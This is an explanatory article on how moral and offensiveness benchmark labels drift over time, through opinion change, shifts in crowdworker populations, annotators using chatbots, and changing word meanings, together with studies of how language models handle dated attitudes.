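| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Ignoring direction, the ratings changed by an average of about a fifth of one step on the scale over more than 20 years. Eriksson and colleagues emphasise how similar the two sets of ratings are, since people generally still find the same behaviours inappropriate. The small changes follow a consistent pattern across countries. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 countries, and flirting became less acceptable in 18 of them.

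The researchers had expected growing individualism to make people stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more tolerant of vulgarity. The first prediction held, but people also became relatively stricter about vulgar behaviour. The researchers give flirting and cursing as examples, although the average rating for cursing rose slightly. They suggest that people may now see public vulgarity as a way of offending others, which would make it inconsiderate too.

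Two surveys can't show whether the changes were gradual or recent. Everyone in the older study rated every combination, while participants in the new one rated a random subset, so the new participants judged each act alongside different comparisons. Both studies used convenience samples, and more than half of the new participants were students, though the analysis adjusts for age and gender. Some items may also have changed meaning. In 2001, people used headphones with portable CD players, while now they often use them to take calls. Averages over ten situations can hide larger changes in one of them.

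Current language models' estimates of everyday norms are off by more than the norms typically change in 20 years. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. The estimates were off by 0.68 to 0.93 steps on average, three to four times the typical change since 2000–2003. The estimated differences between societies were also less than half as large as in the survey. A benchmark based on the older ratings would probably have shown much the same weaknesses.

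### Estimating moral change from old texts

No survey covers most of the things a benchmark might ask about, so some researchers estimate moral change from the language of books and newspapers. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They took a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to the 1990s, aligned so that positions are comparable across decades. They then measured how close a word such as "slavery" lies to known words for virtue and vice. If $q$ is the word's position and $\bar{s}_c$ the average position of the known words in class $c$, the probability that the word belongs to that class is

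$$p(c\mid q)\propto e^{-\lVert q-\bar{s}_c\rVert}$$

"Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War.

To check the method, Xie and colleagues removed each known moral word in turn and had the model classify it as positive or negative. With embeddings from Google Books, it was right 90% of the time. They also compared the model's scores for about 12,000 words with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. The correlation was 0.43, but pleasantness is only a rough proxy for morality ("dessert" is pleasant but not moral). Their most direct test used a 2013 Pew survey of moral views in 40 countries. The scores visibly corresponded to people's answers, but the test covered only eight topics, and the embeddings came from English books of the 1990s.

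A newer method uses the words people think of when they see another word. Many respond to "smoking", for instance, with "unhealthy", "addiction" or "bad". Researchers can't collect these associations from people who lived in the 1850s, so for *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026), Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from historical texts, using how often words appear together and what they mean in context. The network then estimates how strongly a concept is associated with morality in each period, and whether those associations are positive or negative.

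The researchers compared the estimates with associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018. The correlations were about 0.67 for estimates from a corpus of American English and slightly lower for those from *New York Times* articles. These results are better than those of Xie and colleagues, though the two studies used different human data as the standard.

Both checks compare many words at roughly one time. A method can correctly place "violence" below "candy" without being able to tell whether people's view of gambling changed between two decades. Testing that would require comparing estimated changes with survey trends. The one obvious comparison is discouraging, because Xie and colleagues' method classified "gay" as morally irrelevant until the modern day, while 73% of Americans told the General Social Survey in 1973 that same-sex relations were always wrong. The classification was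 partly due to the word coming to mean homosexual only in the 1930s.

The estimates also can't show whether a majority has changed sides, because they measure positions and associations of words, not shares of people. In Xie and colleagues' results, for example, "abortion" is among the ten words that moved most towards the positive side, but its closest moral category in the modern period is still a negative one, cheating. The corpora also end between 1999 and the late 2000s, a decade or more before annotators labelled the AI benchmarks ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101.

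### Which benchmark items are on fast-moving topics

Surveys probably overstate how fast a whole benchmark ages, because pollsters choose questions that divide people. ETHICS includes questions that Gallup doesn't ask, such as whether it is wrong to break into a building. Even on Gallup's questions, the more common answer has clearly reversed for only three of the 16 behaviours tracked since the early 2000s: same-sex relations, having a baby outside marriage and abortion. Opinion on assisted suicide and medical testing on animals is now almost evenly split.

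The items most at risk concern sex, family life, gender and the treatment of animals. Items about drugs are also at risk, since views of marijuana had moved far by the time of Gottfredson's 1981 crime scale. Social Chemistry 101 includes a rule against smoking weed, and GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about sex between unmarried adults. Items about infidelity are much safer, as are most items about ordinary manners. Among the items about manners, those on public displays of emotion and the use of personal devices are the ones to check first.

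Whether a label becomes outdated depends on how close opinion is to an even split as well as how fast it changes. Acceptance of gambling fell by 14 points between 2020 and 2026, but "acceptable" is still the majority answer. Opinion on abortion moved by only five points in the same period, yet the more common answer changed from "wrong" to "acceptable". Setting a refresh interval therefore requires knowing both the rate of change and the current split.

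On the most political topics, the choice of annotators can affect a benchmark's labels more than the year they were collected. Democrats are 46 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept gay or lesbian relations. Replacing Republicans with Democrats in a tenth of an annotator pool would therefore raise the pool's acceptance rate by almost five points, about as much as public acceptance has risen every five years, on average, since 2001.

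## Changes in who the crowdworkers are

On a crowdwork platform, people come and go without researchers having any say in it, and the labels can change with them.

Suppose a pool of annotators consists of two groups. In the first group, 70% of people find some act acceptable, and in the second, 40% do. If the first group makes up 70% of the pool, the share of all annotators who accept the act is

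$$0.7\times 70\%+0.3\times 40\%=61\%$$

If the first group's share later falls to 30%, the overall share answering "acceptable" drops to 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%, or 49%. The majority answer becomes "unacceptable", though nobody has changed their mind. With five random annotators per item, the chance of an "acceptable" label falls from 70% to 48%.

The 12-point drop equals the change in the first group's share (40 points) times the gap between the groups (30 points, or 0.3). A new mix of workers therefore matters only for items on which the groups disagree.

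### Who worked on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, and its workforce changed greatly within a few years. In *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010) combined their own surveys of the platform with two earlier ones. The share of respondents from India rose from 5% in November 2008 to 36% a year later.

The average age of all workers fell from 32.9 to 31.6 in that year, while the average age of American workers rose from 33.6 to 35.4. The overall average fell because there were many more Indian workers, who were younger (26.4 on average in 2009). Similarly, a pool's labels can become more lenient on average while one of its largest groups becomes stricter.

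The exact size of the change is uncertain because respondents chose to take part, and the later surveys paid ten cents instead of one, which may have attracted different people. But Ross and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend across their own surveys from May to November 2009, which used nearly identical methods.

By 2016 the shift had partly reversed. Pew Research Center cites surveys from January and February of that year in which 80% of the workers who responded lived in the United States and 16% in India. If datasets from 2009 and 2016 both accepted workers from any country, this 20-point fall in the Indian share would change the percentage of workers giving a particular answer by two points for every ten-point difference between Indian workers and those who replaced them. The two groups may differ little on clear cases, such as the ETHICS items that workers in India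 checked.

Many researchers accept only workers in the United States, and that part of the pool changed more slowly. *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* (Moss, 2021) reports on these workers using records from CloudResearch, a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of White workers fell, the share aged 18 to 24 rose, and the share of Republicans rose slightly. The workforce became more like the American population in race and party but less like it in age. Moss calls the overall mix remarkably stable.

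Individual workers turned over quickly. On average, 5,906 new American workers joined each month and 27,824 were active, so newcomers equalled about a fifth of the active workforce. Researchers who relabelled a dataset there after a few years would have recruited mostly different people, though they would have been much like the original annotators.

### Conflicting findings on the pandemic

Millions of people lost their jobs after the United States introduced strict social distancing on March 16, 2020, but CloudResearch's data show little sign that they turned to crowdwork. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Stability on Mechanical Turk Despite COVID-19*, found little demographic change in the first months. Moss (2021), in *Mechanical Turk Demographic Trends During the Year of COVID-19*, examined all of 2020, when 129,428 people completed studies through the company's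 tools, nearly 7% more than in 2019. There was no large change in gender, race, ethnicity, age or household income.

Arechar and Rand (2021), in *Turking in the time of COVID*, analyzed 15,539 responses to 23 of their own studies from February to July 2020 and reached a different conclusion. The share of new accounts in a typical study rose from 17% to 34% after social distancing began. The newcomers were younger than experienced workers and more likely to be male, non-White and Republican. They also did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer.

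The two results are compatible. CloudResearch counted nearly everyone who used its tools, and most academic researchers who recruited through them probably admitted only workers with a long record of approved tasks. Arechar and Rand had dropped that requirement on February 24, three weeks before distancing began, so their studies were open to newcomers. Three weeks is also a short baseline for measuring a surge. Among experienced workers, Arechar and Rand found less change, though those who returned during the pandemic were somewhat younger, less often White and less reflective than before. A benchmark's recruitment rules therefore partly determine how much its labels change as the platform's workforce changes.

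The newcomers were less careful too. In a follow-up survey that asked again about age, gender, ethnicity and politics, the experienced workers' answers were 97% consistent, compared with 88% for the newest workers. Three percent of experienced workers failed one simple attention check, compared with 23% of workers who had joined without restrictions. So a more representative pool can still produce less accurate labels.

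### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Researchers can no longer recruit from this pool. According to CloudResearch's *MTurk Is Shutting Down. Migrate to Connect AI* (2026), Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and Amazon announced on August 25 that it would close the marketplace. The platform closed permanently on September 30, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The closure also ended the use of Mechanical Turk workers in two other Amazon labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

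Anyone who relabels a benchmark first labeled on Mechanical Turk now has to recruit workers elsewhere, so a label could change because of the new platform as much as because of the years in between. Having the old and new pools label the same items at the same time would separate the two causes, but that is no longer possible. For example, the word-similarity task that researchers repeated twice on Mechanical Turk in 2019 cannot be run there again.

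Finding the original annotators is also harder. CloudResearch, which sells a rival service, says no other platform can take over the workers' identities, because the accounts belonged to Amazon. Researchers can reach the same people only if they kept another way to contact them. Otherwise, they have only the old labels and whatever they recorded about the annotators.

### How much the mix of annotators matters

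Age and race affect judgments of offensive language, but the average effects are modest. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 Prolific participants, who matched the American population in sex, age and race, rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). The ratings are part of POPQUORN, a dataset covering four annotation tasks. After adjustment for the comment and the participant's other traits, Black participants' ratings were 0.29 points higher than White participants', and those of people aged 60 to 64 were 0.49 points higher than those of people aged 25 to 29. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

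If 30% of a pool changed from workers in their late twenties to people in their early sixties, the average rating would rise by only 0.15 points. That could reverse labels close to a cut-off but hardly any others. The age effects are also less certain than their significance tests suggest, because each participant rated about 50 comments and the analysis adjusted for differences between comments but not between participants. With about 25 people in each age band, a few unusually strict raters can create an apparent age effect. People over 65 rated comments only 0.12 points higher than the youngest adults did, while those aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher.

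Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, from which Pei and Jurgens infer that White annotators probably gave most of the original scores. The correlations are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. In a sample that mirrors the United States, a comment with nine ratings gets five or six from White participants and about one from a Black participant, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of five. At the agreement they report (alpha 0.29), the Spearman–Brown formula implies that this noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.43.

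Ratings also vary with nationality and moral values. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions each rate 40 online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Average ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them.

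Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Individual differences average out as a panel grows, but the country's influence remains if all the annotators live in one country. With 11 annotators per item from one country, the individual component shrinks to 39.5% / 11, or 3.6%, which equals the country and region components combined. On a panel of three or five, which individuals take part therefore matters more than where they live, but on a panel of 50 it matters less.

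Participants also completed a questionnaire about their moral values. Two of the six values it measures helped explain the differences between regions: Care, a concern for preventing harm to others, and Purity, a concern for avoiding physical and spiritual degradation. If a person's Care score was one point above their country's average on a five-point scale, their offensiveness ratings were 0.14 points higher. For Purity, the difference was 0.05. These figures support the claim that individual differences matter more than geography, which is narrower than Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' conclusion that values matter far more than geography. Even if Care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, they would explain only about 3% of the variance between individuals. The rest could come from any other personal difference, such as how readily someone uses the top of a rating scale.

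None of these ratings came from Mechanical Turk. For *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, Levay, Freese and Druckman surveyed about 2,000 of its workers in June 2013, using questions from the American National Election Studies, a national survey. They compared the workers with 3,860 people who had taken the national survey online around the 2012 election. The workers were much younger (31.6 on average, against 47.4), and more than 40% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 10% of the national sample. Only 15% were Republicans, roughly half the national share.

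Levay and colleagues then controlled for nine characteristics: age, gender, race and ethnicity, income, education, marital status, religious unbelief, ideology and party. The remaining gap is the difference between workers and members of the public who were like them in these respects.

| Question | Mechanical Turk | National sample | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt | 82% | 62% | +21 points | +3 points |
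| Supports the death penalty | 54% | 75% | −20 points | −9 points |
| Legal recognition of same-sex couples (1–3) | 2.6 | 2.1 | +0.50 | +0.11 |
| Abortion should be permitted (1–4) | 3.3 | 2.9 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Government should regulate business to protect the environment (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.41 | −0.28 |

Most gaps became much smaller, and Levay and colleagues conclude that measurable traits explain most of the difference between the workers and the public. But 25 of the 39 political measures still differed significantly. On environmental regulation the gap changed direction, so that workers were less favourable than similar members of the public. A nine-point gap on the death penalty is large for a benchmark label, since moral acceptance of the death penalty in Gallup's polls has taken about 20 years to fall that far. (The two samples also answered several months apart, but opinion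 is unlikely to have changed much in that time.)

### Correcting the mix by reweighting

When researchers know each annotator's group, they can correct for a change in the mix of annotators by weighting each person's answers by the group's share of the target mix divided by its share of the actual mix. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, demonstrate a related correction that estimates how likely each demographic group is to take part in a survey and adjusts for the resulting bias.

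In the example of the two groups, suppose the second round has 30 annotators from the first group, of whom 21 accept the act, and 70 from the second, of whom 28 do. The raw acceptance rate is 49%. To restore the original 70–30 mix, researchers give each member of the first group a weight of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and each member of the second 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The 21 acceptances then count as 49 and the 28 as 12, for a weighted rate of 61%. This matches the first round, so opinion has not changed.

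If opinion has also changed, reweighting separates the two effects. Suppose acceptance has fallen by five points in each group, to 65% and 35%. The raw total is then 44%, 17 points below the first round. With the original weights it is 56%, so five points of the fall come from changed opinions and 12 from the new mix of workers.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on the 30 people with large weights. By a standard approximation, the effective sample size is

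$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{30\times 2.33^2+70\times 0.43^2}\approx 57$$

so the 100 weighted annotators are about as informative as 57 unweighted ones. If the first group had disappeared from the platform entirely, no weight could bring it back.

Reweighting to the old mix also reproduces any bias in it. If the two groups are equally large in the population that the benchmark should represent, true acceptance is 55%, not 61% or 49%. Researchers should weight both rounds to the same mix to find out whether opinion has changed, and weight to the population to get an accurate label.

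People in a group who do crowdwork may also differ from those who don't. Republicans on Mechanical Turk may not think like other Republicans, in which case giving them more weight would increase the error. The death penalty gap that remained after nine controls suggests such a difference, either in values or in another trait the survey didn't measure. Reweighting also can't correct for the screening that shaped the 2022 pools of Civil Comments raters, because the weights would account only for the raters' groups, not for what the screening taught them.

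Weighting by politics can hide real changes in moral opinion. Levay and colleagues needed ideology and party to explain much of the gap, but these can change along with moral opinions. If many Americans become more conservative and stricter about some act at the same time, weighting new annotators to match the old political mix will hide part of the change. Age and race are safer for comparing rounds, since they don't change in response to people's opinions.

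Many existing benchmarks can't be corrected this way because nobody recorded who the annotators were. Pei and Jurgens cite an earlier review in which only 12 of 63 offensive-language datasets came with detailed information about the annotators. Even with that information, researchers can't reweight a label from a single annotator, and a panel of five may contain nobody from one of the groups. They would have to estimate how the groups differ across many items at once and assume that those differences hold for similar items.

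### Annotators who let a language model answer

Annotators may now ask a chatbot for their labels, which almost certainly didn't happen in 2020. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the platform's workers used AI to complete their tasks. The share of moral labels that came from a model could be quite different, because a chatbot saves much less effort on a task that requires a click than on one that requires writing. Models have also become far more capable since 2023, so a low rate then would not show that the rate is low now.

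The effect on a label depends on how often models answer and what they say. If a share $s$ of the answers come from a model that says "acceptable" with probability $m$, and a share $a$ of people would say the same, the observed share is

$$(1-s)\,a+s\,m$$

If 46% of answers came from a model that always gives the majority view, an item on which people split 60 to 40 would appear to have 78% support. Two random annotators would agree 66% of the time instead of 52%. The model's answers would hide much of the disagreement among people, but researchers usually take higher agreement as a sign of better data.

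Model-generated labels could also hide a real change of opinion. Suppose that acceptance of some act has fallen from 70% to 35%, but the model still gives the older answer. With the same 46% share, the new labels would show 65% acceptance. A researcher would conclude that the old label was still correct, when most people now disagree with it. The benchmark would then favour models that give the same outdated answer.

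Demographic weights would not help, because they are based on the account holder even when a language model wrote the answer. If both groups in the earlier example used the same model at the same rate, the 30-point gap between them would shrink to 16 points. Differences between countries would probably shrink similarly, as they did when language models estimated everyday norms.

Platforms now try to screen out such answers. CloudResearch says it checks every participant in every study on its current service for AI-written content and suspicious behaviour. But participants often label an item with a single click, which leaves no text to examine. Software can look for other signs, such as pasting answers or leaving the page, though someone who reads the item to a chatbot on a phone may leave no trace.

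## Language models tested on attitudes and language from different years

How misleading a benchmark's scores become when its labels are outdated depends partly on the models being compared, because a change of opinion affects the comparison only if some models' answers fit the old opinion better and others' fit the new one better. Researchers have tested for this by scoring models against survey answers or online posts from different years.

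### The same question in the same country, years apart

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on attitudes from different years, using results from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. It uses 408 questions with ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For each question in each country, it pairs the oldest available result with the newest, giving 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, with survey years between 1985 and 2022. At least 500 people answered each question in each survey, and weights adjust the results to match the national population.

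The Jensen–Shannon distance used for GlobalOpinionQA takes no account of the order of the answers. If every respondent moved from "very bad" to "fairly bad", the distance would be 1, the same as if everyone had moved to "very good". Saha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far along the scale people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $F(j)$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$ or an earlier one, and the $K$ answers are evenly spaced, then

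$$W=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{new}}(j)-F_{\text{old}}(j)\right|$$

Dividing by the number of steps on the scale keeps the result between 0 and 1.

One question asks whether army rule is a good way to govern the country. In Bangladesh, the answers were:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
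| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The differences add up to 75.6 points, or 0.756 of a step, and dividing by the three steps on the scale gives a distance of 0.25. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the change in the percentage, so a ten-point change gives 0.10.

Saha and colleagues sorted the pairs into four bands by this distance. They then asked six language models to estimate the percentages for each year and counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 0.10 of the survey result.

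| Band | Distance between the two surveys | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Model accurate for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 25% | 54–80% |
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% | 44–66% |
| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% | 23–37% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% | 10–20% |

The limit for "stable" is close to the size of difference that sampling alone can produce. When Saha and colleagues drew two random samples of 500 from the same distribution, the median distance between them was 0.016, and for a typical question one comparison in 20 exceeded 0.034. By this test, sampling alone could explain about a tenth of the moderate shifts. Most of the surveys had more than 500 respondents, so the test tends to overstate sampling error, but national surveys often interview people in clusters, which makes their samples less precise than random ones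 of the same size.

The bands measure how much opinion changed between two surveys, not how fast. The gap between surveys ranges from a few years to 34, and Saha and colleagues don't report a typical gap.

### Most shifts leave the modal answer unchanged

In 68.2% of the pairs that shifted, the most common answer was the same in both years. "Very bad" remained the most common answer in Bangladesh even though its share fell from 70% to 39%. A benchmark that records only the most common answer would miss that change and most of the drift in this collection.

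The opposite error is rarer: 8.5% of the stable pairs changed their modal answer. For example, Americans were asked in 1987 and 1992 how much conflict there is between the unemployed and people with jobs. The modal answer changed from "not very strong" to "strong", though the distance between the two distributions was only 0.024.

Together, these percentages imply that the most common answer changed in about 26% of all pairs. A benchmark that recorded the older answers would have been wrong on about a quarter of the questions by the time of the newer survey. Most moral benchmarks probably become outdated more slowly, because the most common answer can change more easily among four, five or ten options than on a right-or-wrong item, and because many benchmark items concern acts that nearly everyone judges the same way.

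Labels that record only the most common answer stay correct longer than the survey percentages do, so unchanged modal answers are enough for a benchmark that tests only for that answer. A benchmark meant to measure how divided people are can be badly out of date even when every label is still correct.

### What models predict for different years

The six models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen. Saha and colleagues wanted to separate errors about a country in general from errors about how it had changed over time. They therefore kept only the three-quarters of question–country combinations on which a model's answer, when the prompt gave no year, came closest to at least one survey.

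The models' estimates for the two years stayed close together. For example, survey answers about abortion in Canada shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar percentages for both years. In survey pairs where answers shifted, both of a model's estimates were nearer to the same survey 80–87% of the time. The two estimates were each nearer to the survey from their own year only 9–15% of the time.

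Accuracy falls in the table partly because no single estimate can be within 0.10 of two distributions that are more than 0.20 apart, so a model that ignores the year must fail on at least one of them. Saha and colleagues also scored each model's undated answer as its answer for both years. This was more accurate than naming the year on stable and moderate pairs, but less accurate on strong shifts (16–25% accurate for both years, against 23–37% when the year was named), so the models have some knowledge of large changes.

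The models' estimates captured the direction of change better than its size. For very strong shifts in opinion, when a model's estimates for the two years differed at all, they usually moved in the same direction as opinion, but typically by only 26–40% as much. The models also predicted noticeable change in 30–36% of the pairs where opinion had been stable.

Performance on the larger shifts varied by subject and region. In the World Values Survey questions, models were accurate for both years in 35% of these pairs from Western countries but only 16% from the Middle East and North Africa. They did about equally well in the two regions when opinion was stable. A benchmark that covers a single year would not reveal this regional difference.

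### Whether undated answers describe the present

People rarely mention the year when they ask a chatbot about a country's attitudes. When the prompt named only the country, the model's answer was closest to the newest survey in 46–48% of cases and to an earlier survey in the rest.

This result is weak evidence that models reflect older attitudes, because choosing a year at random would have produced almost the same figure. For Llama-3.3-70B, the newest survey was the closest match in 54.6% of cases with two survey years, compared with 50% expected by chance. With three or more years, it was the closest match in 36.3% of cases, compared with 30.9% by chance. The model's answers therefore lean slightly towards the present and otherwise have little connection to any date. This is unsurprising, because about three-quarters of its dated estimates were off by more than 0.05, and errors of that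 size can easily determine which of two similar surveys is closer.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested newer versions of four model families: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They combined answers to ten World Values Survey questions into a position on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Their sample covered 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times since about 1999.

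The models placed countries fairly accurately, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed this error by less than 0.01 for every model. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that this result alone is weak evidence, because a prompt without a year already implies the present. Prompts that named earlier years provide stronger evidence. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the movement. For six countries where values had reversed direction, the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 attempts.

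Daryani and colleagues also report that undated answers lag behind the newest survey by 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude). The lag can't be negative, because no survey is later than the newest one, so random errors always increase it. A model that matched each country to one of its surveys at random would lag by about 1.2 surveys. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys (95% interval 0.69 to 1.25), which is hard to distinguish from chance. Gemini and Qwen averaged about 0.7, which is better than chance, so their answers carry some information about the present. The 4.5-year figure probably overstates how dated Gemini's answers are.

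An earlier study seems to disagree. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all of them. The models' answers were closest to the latest round, from 2017 to 2022. The three studies differ in what they asked and how they summarised the results:

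| Study | Countries compared | Named in the prompt | Closest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 to 8 for each model | Neither country nor year | The newest, on average |
| Daryani and colleagues | 36 where values had moved | Country | The newest, on average; also the newest in 36–57% of individual countries |
| Saha and colleagues | Up to 72 | Country | The newest in 46–48% of question–country combinations |

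The findings are compatible because a model can be closer to the newest surveys on average but closer to older ones in most countries. Suppose a model's distances from the newest surveys in three countries are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.11, and its distances from older ones are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The newest surveys are closer on average (0.09 against 0.13), but the older ones are closer in two of the three countries. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in the same data.

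The result from Liu and colleagues also deserves somewhat less weight because their method of choosing countries favoured the latest round. They chose the countries for each model by how well its answers fitted that round, then tested which round fitted best. A country that matched the latest round partly by luck would be selected, and that luck would not extend to the earlier rounds.

A model's answers can also match current opinion even if the model doesn't track how opinion changes over time. Three of the four models in the study by Daryani and colleagues placed countries too far towards self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. Opinion in most of those countries had been moving the same way, so a fixed bias in that direction would make a model's answers look up to date. If opinion started to move back, as American acceptance of same-sex relations has since 2022,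 the same bias would begin to make them look dated.

### Words that change their meaning

Surveys keep their wording constant, but benchmarks of offensive language consist of posts and comments whose words can acquire new meanings. "Gammon", a kind of ham, has become a political insult in Britain. During the pandemic, some terms for Asian communities became more offensive without changing their literal meaning. Other words become less offensive when the people they target reclaim them. *HALTT* (2026) addresses this problem with a dictionary that tracks the senses of hateful terms over more than a century.

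Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset on online attacks in Singapore. For each year, they calculated separate F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the score for hateful posts falls when a model misses them or flags harmless posts as hateful.

Most models' scores on hateful posts fell over the period. GPT-4o, which scored best overall, dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and fail to recognise newer insults.

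Much of the decline seems to have a simpler cause. Hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample, judging by the published scores of one small model, FLAN-T5-small. This share can be calculated because the model labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts is $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of posts that are harmless. When hateful posts are scarcer, a larger share of the posts that a model flags will be false alarms, so its F1 on hateful posts falls even if it judges each post as well as before.

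Combining that mix with GPT-4o's scores gives the model's approximate error rates. GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. If it had been missing new insults, the share of hateful posts it caught should have fallen.

For their main claim, Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models by average score over the six years and compared this ranking with those from four established hate speech benchmarks, which have no dates attached. They did the same for a second experiment, which tested new words. In the table, 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones, and the brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

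| Static benchmark | Correlation with yearly posts | Correlation with new-word test |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

Every interval includes zero, so the data don't show that models with high scores on static benchmarks do worse on the dated posts. A strong positive relationship is also unlikely, since none of the intervals for the yearly posts extends above 0.24. The static benchmarks aren't closely correlated with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.36. With only 20 models, an interval around a single correlation of that size would also just include zero.

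Time is probably not the reason for the mismatch, because the 20 models rank in nearly the same order on the 2017 posts as on the 2022 posts. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published yearly scores, is 0.89. The static benchmarks differ from the Reddit posts in many ways besides age, including where the text came from, what counts as hateful and whether people wrote the examples specifically to fool a model.

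This comparison covers only five years. The dataset was published in 2023, so people presumably judged all the posts by the standards of that time. The comparison can therefore show the effect of changes in what people write, but not of changes in what they find hateful.

The new-word experiment isolates the effect of vocabulary better. It used 341 pairs of sentences, and the only difference within each pair is that a word or phrase from 2020–2023 replaces an older one with the same meaning. The new terms include "doomscrolling", "long covid" and "ice" for cars that run on petrol or diesel. The label should stay the same, but six of the 20 models changed theirs in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Some of these changes may not be due to novelty, because replacing a word with a familiar synonym can also change a model's answer.

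### Classifiers trained before the pandemic

Older research shows a much larger effect of time, but on classifiers. Before general-purpose language models were available, researchers usually trained a classifier on labelled comments from one period and used it on later comments.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 16,850. They trained one classifier only on comments posted before the test period began in November 2019. Its F1 score fell from 0.66 in that month to 0.53 in March 2020 and 0.47 in June. Words such as "lockdown" and "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory mask-wearing) were suddenly common but absent from its training data.

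A second classifier's score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.57, even though its equally large training sample included comments from the test months. Some of the fall must therefore have had another cause, such as harder comments or the older material that still made up two-thirds of the second classifier's training data. The gap between the two classifiers better measures the effect of old training data, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.10 in seven months.

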